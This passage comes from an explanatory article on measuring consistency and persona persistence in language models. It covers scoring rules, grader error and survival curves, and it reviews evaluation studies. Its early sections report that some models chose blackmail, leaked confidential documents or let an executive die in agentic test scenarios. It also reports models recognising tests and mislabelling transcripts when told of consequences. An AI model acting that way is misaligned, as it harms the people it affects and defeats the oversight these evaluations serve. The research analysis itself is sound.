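With no sentence about consequences, Mythos Preview was wrong 27.8% of the time. If the researchers had reported only the 85.6%, a reader could have blamed confusing instructions or a poor understanding of "compliant". But either problem would have caused similar error rates in every condition, because the transcripts and the right answer never changed. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the stated consequence influenced the labels.

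Each percentage comes from 90 judgements of only 18 transcripts, which the team chose because they involved values that Claude models tend to defend. The percentages therefore do not establish how often Claude models mislabel transcripts in general. Other developers' models had much lower error rates in the standard condition, between 1.1% and 14.4%, but these might have been higher with transcripts chosen to provoke errors in those models.

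For *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (October 2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to keep their attention on their own processing, then asked about any experience. The models usually reported experience in the first person, as judged by another language model. Most of the models rarely gave such reports in response to control prompts, which included a similar repetitive task on an unrelated subject and a prompt that introduced ideas about consciousness without the self-focus.

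The controls make it unlikely that a long exchange or the mere mention of consciousness explains the result. They don't rule out the simpler explanation that an instruction to attend to oneself invites the kind of text people write when they meditate. The grader could detect only whether a response claimed an experience, not whether there was one. A rate near 100% under such a prompt is therefore good evidence about how the prompt affects the model's answers, but very weak evidence about consciousness.

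### A replication with no blackmail

A year after the blackmail study, Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, ran two of that study's scenarios, blackmail and corporate espionage, on four newer models: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They tested whether a prompt that makes a model reason through a story about the people affected would reduce harmful actions. They ran each scenario three times per model with this prompt and three times with an ordinary instruction to think step by step. None of the 48 runs ended in a harmful action.

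This zero deserves the same scrutiny as the 96%. If the 48 runs were independent, the upper limit on the true rate would be 6.1% by the one-sided calculation behind the rule of three, or 7.4% by a two-sided 95% interval. But the runs came from only two scenarios, so the real uncertainty is larger. Each model had 12 runs, for which the one-sided limit is 22%.

Some of the runs also stopped too early. The story prompt made the models write so much that all 12 blackmail runs using it reached the length limit before a final decision, and at least one blackmail run with the ordinary prompt also broke off. Cooper and Velásquez report that the reasoning was heading towards refusal every time and count these runs as not harmful. That is probably right, but a run that ends before the decision is weaker evidence than a refusal. Excluding just the 12 story-prompt runs raises the one-sided limit for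 the remaining 36 to 8.0%.

The replication is small, but it shows that these four models behave differently from the five in Anthropic's chart. With the ordinary prompt, each of the four clearly refused at least twice and never blackmailed anyone. A model with DeepSeek-R1's 79% blackmail rate would avoid blackmail in even two complete runs only about 4% of the time. The replication doesn't refute the original finding, because none of the four was among the 16 models in the 2025 study, and Cooper and Velásquez don't claim that it does. They had decided in advance that if no model misbehaved with the ordinary prompt, the test could not show whether the story prompt helped.

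They suggest that the scenarios had been public for so long that developers' training now covers them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this cannot have happened in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text, because Anthropic states that this stage was complete before it published the blackmail study. Later safety training is a better explanation. Anthropic says it improved that training considerably after the Claude 4 models, and Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports its claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test.

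A perfect score might reflect better values, familiarity with this kind of story, or both. In *From 8B to Frontier*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never blackmailed Kyle in 100 runs, but it identified the scenario as a test. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which suppressing the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. That is far below 96%, so recognition probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

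The scenario still brought out blackmail in some developers' models. *From 8B to Frontier* found rates of 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94% for DeepSeek V3.2, against 0% or 1% for the newest Claude and GPT models it tested. Cooper and Velásquez could have got a very different result with a different set of four models.

A 0% rate in one scenario can be as misleading as a high rate. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, never blackmailed anyone in the standard version of that rerun, apparently because it could not carry out the plan coherently. But it leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs of the espionage scenario and let the executive die in 11% of runs of the emergency scenario.

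## How "consistent" is defined and graded

A consistency figure depends on a rule for when two answers count as the same, or for when a single answer is acceptable, just as Anthropic's blackmail rates depended on a rule for what counted as blackmail. Different rules can give very different percentages for the same transcripts.

### Scoring the same ten answers

Suppose the invented author asks the assistant one question ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and groups together the replies that mean the same thing. The simplest score is the share of runs that match the most common answer:

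size of the largest group / K

where K is the number of runs. If nine replies agree and one differs, the score is 90%.

Mean pairwise agreement compares every run with every other run. If c_a is the number of runs that gave answer a, the score is

Σ c_a(c_a − 1) / (K(K − 1))

Ten runs make 45 pairs. One odd reply spoils nine of them, so 36 of the 45 pairs match and the score is 80%.

| Ten replies | Share matching the most common answer | Mean pairwise agreement |
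|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 100% |
| Nine alike, one different | 90% | 80% |
| Five of one answer, five of another | 50% | 44% |
| Five alike, the other five all different | 50% | 22% |
| All different | 10% | 0% |

The share of replies matching the most common answer ignores how the other replies are spread, and it is usually higher than the share of reply pairs that agree. If 19 of 20 replies match, an author could truthfully report 95% by the first measure or 90% by the second.

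Both measures need someone to decide which replies mean the same thing, which is slow work for long texts. Text embeddings automate it. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An author can choose a threshold and report

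number of pairs with a cosine above the threshold / number of pairs

The result can depend heavily on the threshold. If every pair of replies has a cosine similarity between 0.85 and 0.94, the assistant scores 100% consistency at a threshold of 0.80 and 0% at 0.95.

Embedding similarity can also be high when replies differ in the part that matters. "Take the job, because the pay is good" and "Don't take the job, although the pay is good" share a subject and most of their words but give opposite advice. In one test reported by Lee and Park (2026) in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.967 out of 1 for similarity between its replies, but chose a different action 82% of the time after seeing its own earlier answer.

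### Ten successes in a row

Many users care about whether an assistant gets through a whole series of attempts without failing. The measure for this is pass^k, the probability of success on all of k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k

A 95% success rate per attempt gives 0.95^10, or about 60%, for ten in a row. For 20 in a row it gives 36%. To have a 95% chance of ten straight successes, an assistant needs a success rate of about 99.5% on each one. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of *at least one* success in k attempts, which suits claims about capability. At 95% per attempt, pass@10 is practically 100%.)

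The 60% figure assumes that runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario are often far from independent. The two assistants described earlier looked alike in a single pass through 20 scenarios, although one always fails the same scenario and the other fails at random 5% of the time. If an author runs each scenario ten times, the first will pass all ten runs in 95% of scenarios and the second in about 60%, so their pass^k scores will differ.

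Estimating the chance that a model passes a scenario k times in a row takes at least k runs of each scenario. If a scenario has c passes in n runs, the usual estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only passes. With nine passes in ten runs and k = 3, the estimate is 84/120, or 70%. The overall score is the average of these estimates across scenarios.

### Agreement by chance

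Two unrelated sets of answers can still agree often. Suppose an assistant answers a yes/no questionnaire twice and says "yes" 95% of the time on each occasion. If the two sets were unrelated, both answers to a question would be "yes" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both "no" with probability 0.05 × 0.05, giving an expected agreement rate of 90.5%.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

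κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the assistant's two sets of answers agree on 95% of questions, and chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

The counts show why the value is so low. With 200 questions, each set of answers contains 190 yeses and 10 noes. Agreement of 95% means that the sets differ on ten questions, so they share only five noes. The assistant therefore changes half of its original noes to yes the second time. If the noes are refusals to do something dangerous, these reversals are a serious problem that the 95% figure obscures.

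When a test repeats the same pass-or-fail scenarios, kappa estimates ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A low kappa suggests that the failures are scattered over different scenarios.

Kappa is unstable when nearly all the answers are alike, because it then depends on a few rare answers, and changing a few of them can shift it a lot. If the assistant says "yes" to everything both times, kappa is undefined (0/0), even though the assistant repeated itself perfectly. The four counts used to calculate kappa (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no) are more informative than kappa or percentage agreement, and they fit on one line.

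### Settings that raise agreement

An author can raise a consistency score without changing the model, most simply by lowering the temperature. In the earlier example where the only possible tokens were "yes" and "no", going from temperature 1 to 0.5 raises mean pairwise agreement from 61% to 79%.

Offering few answer options has a similar effect. Two random choices agree half the time if the options are "yes" and "no", and a tenth of the time if there are ten options. Even when answers are not random, a short list puts replies that would have differed in their reasons or conditions into the same category.

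Fixed formats can raise embedding scores by adding identical text to every reply. Lee and Park asked 12 models to answer either freely or in JSON, a format with labelled fields. Average similarity rose from 0.960 to 0.977 with JSON. The gain disappeared when they removed the labels and punctuation before measuring, so it came mainly from the repeated labels.

These settings are reasonable for a program that sorts messages into five categories, since people will use it that way. The score applies to the program with those settings, and is weak evidence of how the same model behaves in open conversation.

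Agreement also does not make an answer correct. A model that calls every number prime gives the same answer on every run, even when the number is not prime. Of the four measures above, only pass^k requires a standard of success, and its results are no more reliable than the grader who applies that standard. Inconsistency is not always a fault, since a person who asks twice for a birthday poem probably wants two different poems.

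### Favourite flowers and other identity questions

These problems are especially acute for claims about a stable identity, because many identity questions have no correct answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) included a self-image test in *AwarenessBench*, their benchmark of 18 models. They took an existing collection of security questions, the kind websites use to verify customers, and removed those that presuppose a human life, such as the name of a first girlfriend. They asked each model the remaining 52 questions, on topics such as its favourite flower or ice cream flavour, in ten independent sessions.

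Their score for each question is Simpson's index, which adds up the squares of the shares that each answer received:

Σ (c_a / K)²

This measure is close to mean pairwise agreement, except that it also pairs each run with itself. With ten runs, it equals 0.1 plus 0.9 times the pairwise agreement. A model that never gives the same answer twice scores 0.10 rather than zero, and a model with nine matching answers out of ten scores 0.82.

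The design has two good features. The questions came from someone else's collection, and the stated reason for removing some of them is unrelated to how well models did. But the 520 answers per model come from only 52 questions, and the score depends on whether the grader treats "rose" and "red roses" as the same answer.

The sessions were independent, so the test measures consistency across repeated runs. This is not enough to support Li and colleagues' interpretation of stable answers as a sign of a continuous identity over time. A model that always replied that it had no favourite flower could get a perfect score, and a model could also score well because one flower is by far the most common in its training data. Models with higher overall scores on the benchmark tended to do worse on this test. Li and colleagues conclude that current training leaves self-image weak, but the result could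 also mean that these models have no strong default answer to a question about flowers.

An agent can also repeat facts about itself without acting on them. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, consider an agent whose identity consists of a name, a role and a constraint such as protecting privacy. Each part can influence a decision only if it is active at that moment, for example because it is in the text the model is processing. An agent may retrieve its name when asked for it and its privacy rule when asked about privacy, yet the rule may not be active when the agent decides whether to send a file.

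One proposal measures the consistency of an agent's identity with two scores, both computed over stretches of its activity. The weak score is the share of stretches in which every part of the identity is active at some point. The strong score is the share in which all the parts are active at the same moment, so it can never be higher than the weak score. An agent that recalled every part during each stretch, but only one at a time, would get 100% on the weak score and 0% on the strong one. Even a strong score of 100% would not guarantee good behaviour, since a model can fail to follow a rule that is in its context.

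### A method tested with its inventors' own indices

Lee and Park's study is a useful case because they devised a method for making models more consistent, the indices that measure its success and the test scenarios. Their method, the Cognitive Kernel Model, is a prompt that requires a model to sort its information into facts, heuristics (inferences and assumptions) and emotions (signals of what matters) before choosing an action. The paper discloses that one of the two researchers has applied for patents on parts of the method.

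The study contains 37,403 observations, nearly all from 26 models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They come from just eight scenarios, all in Korean and about students' everyday decisions. Lee and Park wrote ten scenarios and dropped two that a pilot showed were not ambiguous enough to make responses vary. This is understandable in a study of variability, but it favours scenarios with some inconsistency to remove.

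Lee and Park's main index is the average cosine similarity between each reply and the average of all ten replies. The method raised it from about 0.95 by 0.016 in 19 older models and by 0.021 in 12 newer ones. The index rose in 17 of the older models and all of the newer ones. They also report an effect size of 3.08 for the newer models, where statisticians usually call 0.8 large. An effect size divides the average change by how much the results vary, and Lee and Park acknowledge that the very small variation between the models' averages inflates the number. The direction of the effect is well supported across models, but the change is small.

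The abstract reports an 82% fall in decision flips, where the model chose a different action in a second round. Both rates behind that figure come from models using the new method. The flip rate was 0.385 when models did not see their earlier answer before choosing again, and 0.069 when they did. With a plain prompt it was 0.080, so the method reduced flips by only about 14% from that baseline. Even this comparison may be unequal, because the paper describes the plain-prompt runs as single-turn.

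Lee and Park ran a demanding control. They suspected that *any* form with labelled fields might make replies more alike, so they tested three sham versions with the same number of fields but irrelevant labels.

| Fields the model had to fill in | Similarity | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 0.952 | 0.080 |
| Colour, animal, weather, food, mood | 0.962 | 0.082 |
| Time, place, participant, activity, object | 0.962 | 0.419 |
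| Meaningless symbols | 0.962 | 0.116 |
| Facts, heuristics, emotions | 0.974 | 0.069 |

The sham forms produced about 45% of the gain in similarity. Lee and Park attribute the other 55% to the content of their categories. That is plausible, though the categories' advantage over meaningless symbols was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095). The third row is odd, and they suggest only tentatively that details like time and place may prompt a model to reconsider.

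The control is valuable because it could have shown that the categories added nothing, and it showed that they account for only part of the effect. Removing the JSON labels also eliminated a result that had looked significant. Other choices leave room for doubt. The method had no effect when measured with a second embedding model, which Lee and Park attribute to that model's poor handling of Korean. They also left GPT-4.1 mini out of the main analysis, partly because it was the only model that flipped more often after seeing its earlier answer. OpenAI had announced the model's retirement two days before data collection began, and the paper reports results with and without it.

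Lee and Park's data also show how much measured consistency depends on the index. When they gave models a fixed earlier state and ran them repeatedly, the share of runs matching the most common action was close to 100%. But when the older models saw their own earlier answers, their flip rates ranged from 1% to 85%. An author who used only the first index could have called all these models almost perfectly consistent.

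Lee and Park claim only greater consistency in the Korean scenarios they tested, and state that they have not shown better reasoning or decisions. The evidence supports this limited claim. A broader claim would need scenarios and measures from people with no stake in the method.

### When the grader makes mistakes

All the calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its *sensitivity*, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of consistent answers that it correctly passes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of inconsistent answers that it wrongly passes. If the true consistency rate is θ, the expected score is

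θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

Suppose a grader passes every consistent answer but also 60% of inconsistent ones. If the assistant is truly consistent 85% of the time, its expected score is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.60, or 94%. That is nine points too high, even though the grader judges 91% of all answers correctly.

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it as

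θ = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here that is (0.94 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), which recovers the true 85%.

Grader errors can also make a model look worse than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. This grader overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above, so an assistant with a true rate of 95% would score 87%. When most answers are good, a modest tendency to reject good ones lowers the score more than a larger tendency to accept bad ones raises it.

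In practice, an author has to estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both the grader and human experts have labelled. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from this sample with the uncertainty from the test. Suppose an assistant passes 188 of 200 independent scenarios, or 94%. Suppose also that, in the calibration set, the grader passes all 50 answers that experts called consistent and 30 of the 50 they called inconsistent.

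| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, ignoring grader error | 94% | 89.8% to 96.5% |
| Corrected for grader error | 85% | 74% to 100% |

If the true rate is 85%, the uncorrected interval misses it, and collecting more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The corrected interval contains the true rate but is much wider, because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is 0.4 here, and so multiplies every error in the score by 2.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small, meaning the grader is little better than chance. In that case, the solution is to use a better grader.

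A calibration set also needs enough inconsistent answers. If an assistant is 95% consistent, a random hundred of its answers will contain about five inconsistent ones, far too few to estimate how often the grader misses them. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten consistent and ten inconsistent answers, then using the results to decide which type to label more of. Their correction stays valid if the proportion of inconsistent answers differs between the calibration set and the test, but the grader's error rates must be the same in both. A grader that reliably catches crude lies may miss subtle ones, so its error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's.

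### How many human raters

The correction treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that the experts agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. That assumption is safe for arithmetic, but whether a reply "kept its values" is a matter of judgement. If three experts split two to one, a majority vote produces the same label as a unanimous verdict.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how many raters such judgements need. They built a simulator from five datasets in which several people had rated each item for qualities such as toxicity or the safety of a chatbot's replies. One simulated model answered like the human raters, and a second answered like them with added noise. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of raters per item to find out when a statistical test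 could reliably tell the two models apart.

About 1,000 ratings in total were enough for every dataset on at least one measure, but almost always with more than ten raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), by two of the researchers, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. The best balance between items and raters depends on what the author wants to measure. Adding items usually helps more than adding raters when testing whether a model matches the majority verdict, but more raters are better when the spread of opinion matters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can be a worthwhile use of a fixed budget.

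*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This is compatible with the previous result, though the two seem to conflict, because going from one rater to two is very different from going from three to more than ten, and the studies used different measures of success.

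*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same Google and Rochester group, found that the simulations had been too optimistic. They had treated every rating as independent, but one person usually rates many items and may be strict or lenient with all of them. Keeping each person's ratings together in the calculations raised the number of ratings needed on the toxicity dataset from 500 to 2,500 for four of the eight measures. Counting ten runs of one scenario as ten scenarios creates much the same problem.

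None of these studies sets a minimum number of experts for validating a consistency grader. They examine how to tell two models apart, mostly on questions where people disagree in good faith. Their most useful lesson for a claim like "95% kept its values" is to keep each expert's verdict, because if ten experts split six to four on many of the passes, the 95% depends heavily on who did the grading.

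### Graders from the same family

Developers increasingly use one of their own models to grade another. For its 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, to summarise training transcripts so that it could screen them for worrying behaviour. Opus 4.7 also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have. Opus 4.8 scored best on 8 of 15 dimensions. A variant of Opus 4.7 worked with another Claude model, Mythos Preview, on about 2,600 automated audit sessions.

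Models from one developer share much of their training, so they may also share blind spots. If a newer model and the older model grading it were both trained to treat a certain kind of evasive answer as honest, the older model will pass that answer every time the newer one gives it.

Agreement between two lenient graders is weak evidence that they are accurate, because shared mistakes make them look more reliable. If an assistant's true consistency rate is 85%, and two graders each pass all of its consistent answers and 60% of its inconsistent ones, each grader will report a rate of 94%. The graders will agree on about 93% of answers if their mistakes are independent, and on 100% if they make exactly the same mistakes.

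Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It checked whether the grader gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's, and concluded that such favouritism was not a large influence. That check cannot detect a mistake that both models would make about an unlabelled answer.

Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran similar evaluations on a smaller set of scenarios, which partly reduces the concern. None of this shows that the scores were wrong. A developer could find out how much the choice of grader matters by having human experts and a model from another company regrade a sample, including many answers that the original grader passed, since any failures it missed would be among them.

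## Measuring persistence over turns, sessions and time

Even a perfect grader can only establish what an assistant did in the conversations that took place. The claim that "the persona held in 95% of conversations" means very little without the length of those conversations, which could be five messages or five hundred.

Suppose an assistant plays a persona, such as a tutor with a name and a history, and has a 1% chance of permanently losing it on each turn (one user message and the reply). The share of conversations in which the assistant still has the persona after t turns is then 0.99^t.

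| Turns | Conversations still intact |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |

Every row describes the same assistant, so an author can get a high figure just by keeping the conversations short. A result of 95% after 50 turns would mean a risk of about 0.1% per turn, a tenth of the risk implied by 95% after 5 turns.

### Survival curves

A graph of the share still intact against time is a *survival curve*. Medical researchers use such curves to show how long patients live after a treatment. The *hazard* at turn t, h(t), is the chance of drifting at that turn for a conversation that has not drifted before. The share that survives to turn t is

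S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Real models often don't have the constant hazard that keeps the arithmetic simple. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, a well-known experiment on children's self-control. At each of 20 steps, a model could either wait or eat its marshmallow, and a model that waited to the end earned two. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, about 82% lasted all 20 steps. A constant hazard of 1% per step would give the same total, but about 6% of the runs ended at the first step, and the risk after that averaged about 0.7% per step.

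The shape of the curve also differed between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, had a second peak late in the run, which a five-step test would have missed.

Persona drift is usually harder to identify than an event like eating a marshmallow. An author has to decide how much the replies may change before they count as drift, and whether a persona that returns after one odd reply has drifted at all. Two authors who decide differently could draw quite different survival curves from the same transcripts.

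The hazard can also fall without any conversation becoming safer. Suppose half of all conversations have a 10% risk of drift per turn and the other half have none. Among conversations that have not yet drifted, the average risk is 5% on the first turn but only 1.2% on the twentieth, because most of the at-risk conversations have already drifted.

This may partly explain a surprising result in *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025). The study followed nine models that had answered a question correctly and then received up to eight messages pressing them to change their answer. An abrupt change in the user's approach from one message to the next made a model much more likely to give way, yet the risk was lower the more the approach had changed in total. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that the models adapt. But the conversations that lasted through several abrupt changes may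 have been ones in which the model was unlikely to give way from the start.

### Conversations that end before anything happens

If a test ends before any drift occurs, it shows only that the behaviour stayed consistent for at least that long, and drift might still have occurred later. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*.

Suppose an author starts 20 conversations and plans to follow each for 30 turns. One drifts at turn 5. Nine users leave after turn 10 with the persona intact. Of the ten conversations that remain, two drift at turn 20 and eight reach turn 30. The author could calculate the persistence rate in three ways:

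- Counting 3 drifts in 20 conversations gives 85%, but this assumes that the nine conversations that ended early would all have lasted.
- Leaving those nine out gives 8 of 11, or 73%, but this throws away the evidence that they survived ten turns.
- The Kaplan-Meier method, the standard way to draw a survival curve, counts each conversation for as long as it was running. At turn 5, 19 of 20 survived, and at turn 20, 8 of 10 did. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.80 gives 76%.

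The third answer is the best if users left for reasons unrelated to drift. If they left because the persona was starting to drift, even 76% is too high. The curve also stops at turn 30, where the eight survivors are censored.

A perfect record has the same limit. Suppose ten conversations of 20 turns each show no drift in any of the 200 turns. If the risk of drift is the same at every turn, the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1.5% per turn. At that rate, only 47% of conversations would still be free of drift after 50 turns. Without the assumption of constant risk, the ten conversations give no information about drift after turn 20.

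Running more sessions does not show whether a behaviour persists in long conversations if each session is short, because an assistant with no memory between sessions starts again at turn one every time. Fifty five-turn sessions spread over six months give fifty observations of the fifth turn but no data on later turns.

### Who keeps the persona going

A model's behaviour can persist because of its training, but also because a tester supplies the same prompt, memory file or style of conversation each time. An accident with Paul, a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, made it possible to separate these two causes. Paul's user sent an ordinary greeting, and the assistant replied as if Paul were somebody else.

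*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced the fault to the software around the model. The software sent the description of Paul at the start of a session but left it out on later turns, although the conversation history was still there. Fraile Navarro then recreated the situation with and without the description. Most of the sessions included "heartbeats", automatic messages that tell the assistant to check whether it has anything to do.

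| What the model received before the test message | Result |
|---|---|
| Description on every turn, with 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| Description on the first turn only, with 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 failed |
| Description on the first turn only, with a human conversation rich in the persona | 0 of 20 lost the persona |
| Description removed, then restored for the test message | 0 of 10 failed |

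A tester who ran only the first version could have reported perfect persistence and credited the model, but the same model failed in 37 of 40 sessions when the software stopped repeating the description. The third row shows that a user's conversation can also maintain a persona for a while without the description. When the model dropped the Paul persona, it usually identified itself as Claude, the identity it had learned in training.

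After the user corrected the assistant, some sessions returned to apparently normal conversation, which could hide the loss of the persona. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had the description throughout. These counts use a coding scheme devised after the graders disagreed; the original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. The experiments cover one persona on one model, so they don't show how often other personas are lost this way.

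A persona that depends on a repeated prompt can still be useful. A company selling a tutoring service needs its tutor to stay the same and may not care whether the model or the software keeps it that way. The distinction matters when someone claims that the *model* has a lasting identity.

Four controls help tell the sources apart. Suppose a tester opens each session by pasting in a page of notes about Juniper, a wry botanist, and Juniper appears in 19 of 20 sessions. The simplest control is to run fresh sessions without the notes, on an account with its memory features turned off. If Juniper never appears, the notes were necessary for the persona to appear.

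The tester can also try a different cue, such as notes of equal length about a brisk accountant. If the accountant also appears in 19 of 20 sessions, the model is adopting whatever persona it is given. If the accountant turns out to be wry and fond of plants, some of Juniper's traits probably come from the model.

A neutral user is necessary because the tester's own messages are a cue. Someone who has talked to Juniper for weeks may use the same jokes, symbols and affectionate tone in a fresh session without noticing. A stranger, or a fixed script of plain questions, removes that influence.

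The grader should not know which condition produced which transcript, because a person who hopes to find Juniper may see it in an ambiguous reply. The tester can remove the names and pasted notes, shuffle the transcripts from all the conditions, and ask someone else which ones show the same character. In the main experiment, Fraile Navarro hid the conditions from both graders, first a model from another developer and then a human.

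### An identity that returned "every single time"

In a post on a public forum, one user made a common kind of persistence claim. After two months of conversations with Grok, GPT and Claude models, the user reported that the same identity-like pattern came back "every single time" certain conditions were reapplied, even after full resets. The user checked how the models reacted to a set of symbols, how they anchored themselves emotionally, whether they kept their place in a narrative, and whether their style and decisions stayed stable when the wording or platform changed. The user reported variance under 8% on a self-designed metric. The user did not claim that the models were conscious, and asked whether other people had seen anything similar.

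The post leaves a lot unstated:

- how many sessions there were, how long they lasted and how many took place on each platform
- which versions of the models the author used, and whether their memory features were on
- what the 8% is a percentage of
- who scored the replies, and whether that person knew what to expect
- what would have counted as the pattern failing to return
- what happened in sessions without the author's conditions

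The post mentions an attached paper on the protocol and results, which may answer some of these questions.

The observation itself is plausible. Models from three companies share no memory of the author, so a pattern that appears in all of them has to come from something else they have in common. That could be the conditions or similar training. Similar training fits the author's suggestion that certain identities act as *attractors*, states that conversations tend to fall into. An attractor should draw in conversations that begin in different ways, whereas a pattern produced by the conditions should change when they do. The conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 are better evidence of an attractor because most of them reached the same themes from varied openings.

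The 8% figure would also need a comparison with how much unrelated conversations vary on the same scale, because a similarity metric can give high scores to replies that differ in important ways. If unrelated conversations also vary by less than 8%, the figure is no evidence of a particular identity.

If the report is accurate, it supports the claim that one person's way of talking can bring out a similar character in three families of models. The author could test this by giving the conditions to ten other people, along with a set of decoy conditions.

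### What a persona says about itself and how it behaves

Larger studies have found both stability and drift, sometimes in the same conversation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to play people with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In the first experiment, the personas were very repeatable across 3,473 separate conversations. The assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model and the wording of the prompt accounted for little.

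The second experiment followed 1,370 conversations for 18 turns. The conversation partner was a model instructed to ask simple questions and offer no opinions. At three points, each persona filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three of the seven models also scored the conversation so far on a matching questionnaire, without seeing the persona instructions. Scores could range from 0 to 36.

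| Persona and source of score | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ADHD, self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Strong ADHD, raters | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD, self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate ADHD, raters | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| No persona, raters | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The self-reports alone would have suggested almost perfect persistence, but the model still had its persona instructions when it filled in the questionnaire, so it could answer correctly by consulting them. The raters judged only what the persona said in conversation, and their scores for the strong version fell by a fifth. At turn 18 they still gave it 14.0, compared with 1.8 for a model with no persona.

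The true decline could be larger or smaller than measured. The raters read all the turns so far, so each score mixes early and late behaviour. If the scores work like an average over the text, the last six turns alone would score about 11.4, not 14.0. But Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the topic may have moved away from subjects where ADHD shows, or that raters may treat longer texts differently. They also note that 18 turns are too few to show whether the decline continues or levels off, which is again a censoring problem.

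*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found a similar decline over long dialogues. Models with assigned personas became less like those personas and more like the same models with no persona. Drift can start early. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, a Meta model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

### How earlier turns change later answers

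*PICon*, the study of persona agents that found large differences in consistency between fresh sessions, also measured consistency within a session. It asked each agent ten basic questions, such as its year of birth, then 40 probing ones, and then the first ten again. Most of the eight groups of agents scored close to or above the 63 human participants, who lost points for replies like "I already answered that." Three groups did much worse, and one agent changed its birth year from 1999 to 1944.

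The repeat questions within a session should have been easy because the model's earlier answers were still in the conversation. In a fresh session, Character.ai, a commercial service, averaged only 0.55 out of 1. *PICon* also repeated the fresh-session test on the other seven groups, with the randomness of their replies minimised and the questions in a different order. Five became slightly more consistent, but the group called Consistent LLM fell from 0.31 to 0.15.

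*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), mainly examined the order of questions. Its test framework, PERSIST, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models in 250 random orders and with 100 sets of paraphrases, and collected more than two million responses. The models answered one question at a time with the earlier questions and answers still in view, so each new order gave them a different conversation history. The variation in a model's answers across orders shows how much that history mattered.

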